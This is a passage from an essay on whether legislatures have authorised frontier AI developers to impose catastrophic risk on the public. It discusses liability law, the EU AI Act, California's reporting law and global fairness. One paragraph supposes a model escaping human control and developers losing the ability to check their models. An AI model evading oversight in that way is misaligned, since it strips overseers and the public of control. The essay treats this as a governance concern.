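### What legislatures have authorised

The developers can also say that they answer to the law. Truthdig quotes Altman as saying "we have to work within the democratic process", even though it is slow. Amodei accepts in a policy essay that regulation makes products less likely to cause harm, but warns that it can also reduce their benefits and that regulators often lack the information they need.

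Much of the law works by making people pay for harm they have already caused. This gives a company a reason to guard against ordinary accidents, but too little reason to guard against ones whose damage could exceed everything it owns. Anthropic says in its prospectus that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Saeri and colleagues note that the public also depends on engineers and manufacturers for safety in aviation and medicine, but those industries have mandatory standards and enforcement that AI mostly lacks. The experts they surveyed gave developers and governments the main responsibility for AI's risks, and rated users and the affected public as the most vulnerable.

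The European Union's 2024 AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce large-scale risks. A 2025 California law requires large frontier AI developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. These laws place duties on companies, but they do not record a decision by the public to accept some chance of extinction, so a company's compliance does not show that the public has accepted that risk.

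By December 2026, no legislature seems to have voted to let companies expose the public to such a risk. Rost mentions that the House of Lords, the unelected upper house of the British Parliament, debated a superintelligence moratorium early that year, but a debate doesn't authorise anything.

The companies have sometimes offered the public a part in their decisions. Altman told *The New Yorker* in 2016 that OpenAI planned to let large parts of the world elect representatives to a new governance board, because if he were an outsider he would ask why these people got to decide what happened to him. Truthdig reports that OpenAI never did this. Lazar and Pascal welcome smaller experiments in which companies ask the public for advice, but distinguish democratic input from democratic control. A company that invites comments still chooses the questions and decides what to do with the answers. Lazar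 and Pascal also think no board of directors, whatever its legal structure, can adequately represent everyone whose life the technology would change.

An elected legislature could give the companies real authorisation, at least for its own citizens, but it would then need a way to supervise them. Rost argues that delegation to bodies such as central banks works because a legislature can monitor them, judge their performance and take the power back. Monitoring and judging frontier AI developers would be difficult if even they are losing the ability to check their models. Taking the power back would also be useless after a model had escaped human control, just as a village can't recall gene-drive mosquitoes that are already breeding.

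A legislature's vote would also bind only some of the people at risk. The United States and China together have about a fifth of the world's population, and China's people do not choose their legislature in competitive elections. If both countries approved the development of superintelligence, a Nigerian farmer would face the same danger as their citizens without having had a vote in either country. The two governments could bind each other by agreement, but they could no more waive his claims than Red and Blue could waive the photographer's.

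A ban might deprive the farmer of medicines that AI would have produced, but he had no claim on American companies to invent them, so on Mill's view he would lose an advantage he had hoped for rather than something he had a right to keep. A legislature can therefore justify a ban more easily than it can justify authorising its companies to endanger people abroad. Still, someone dying of a disease that AI might have cured would lose a great deal, and legislators who voted for a ban would owe that person an explanation too.
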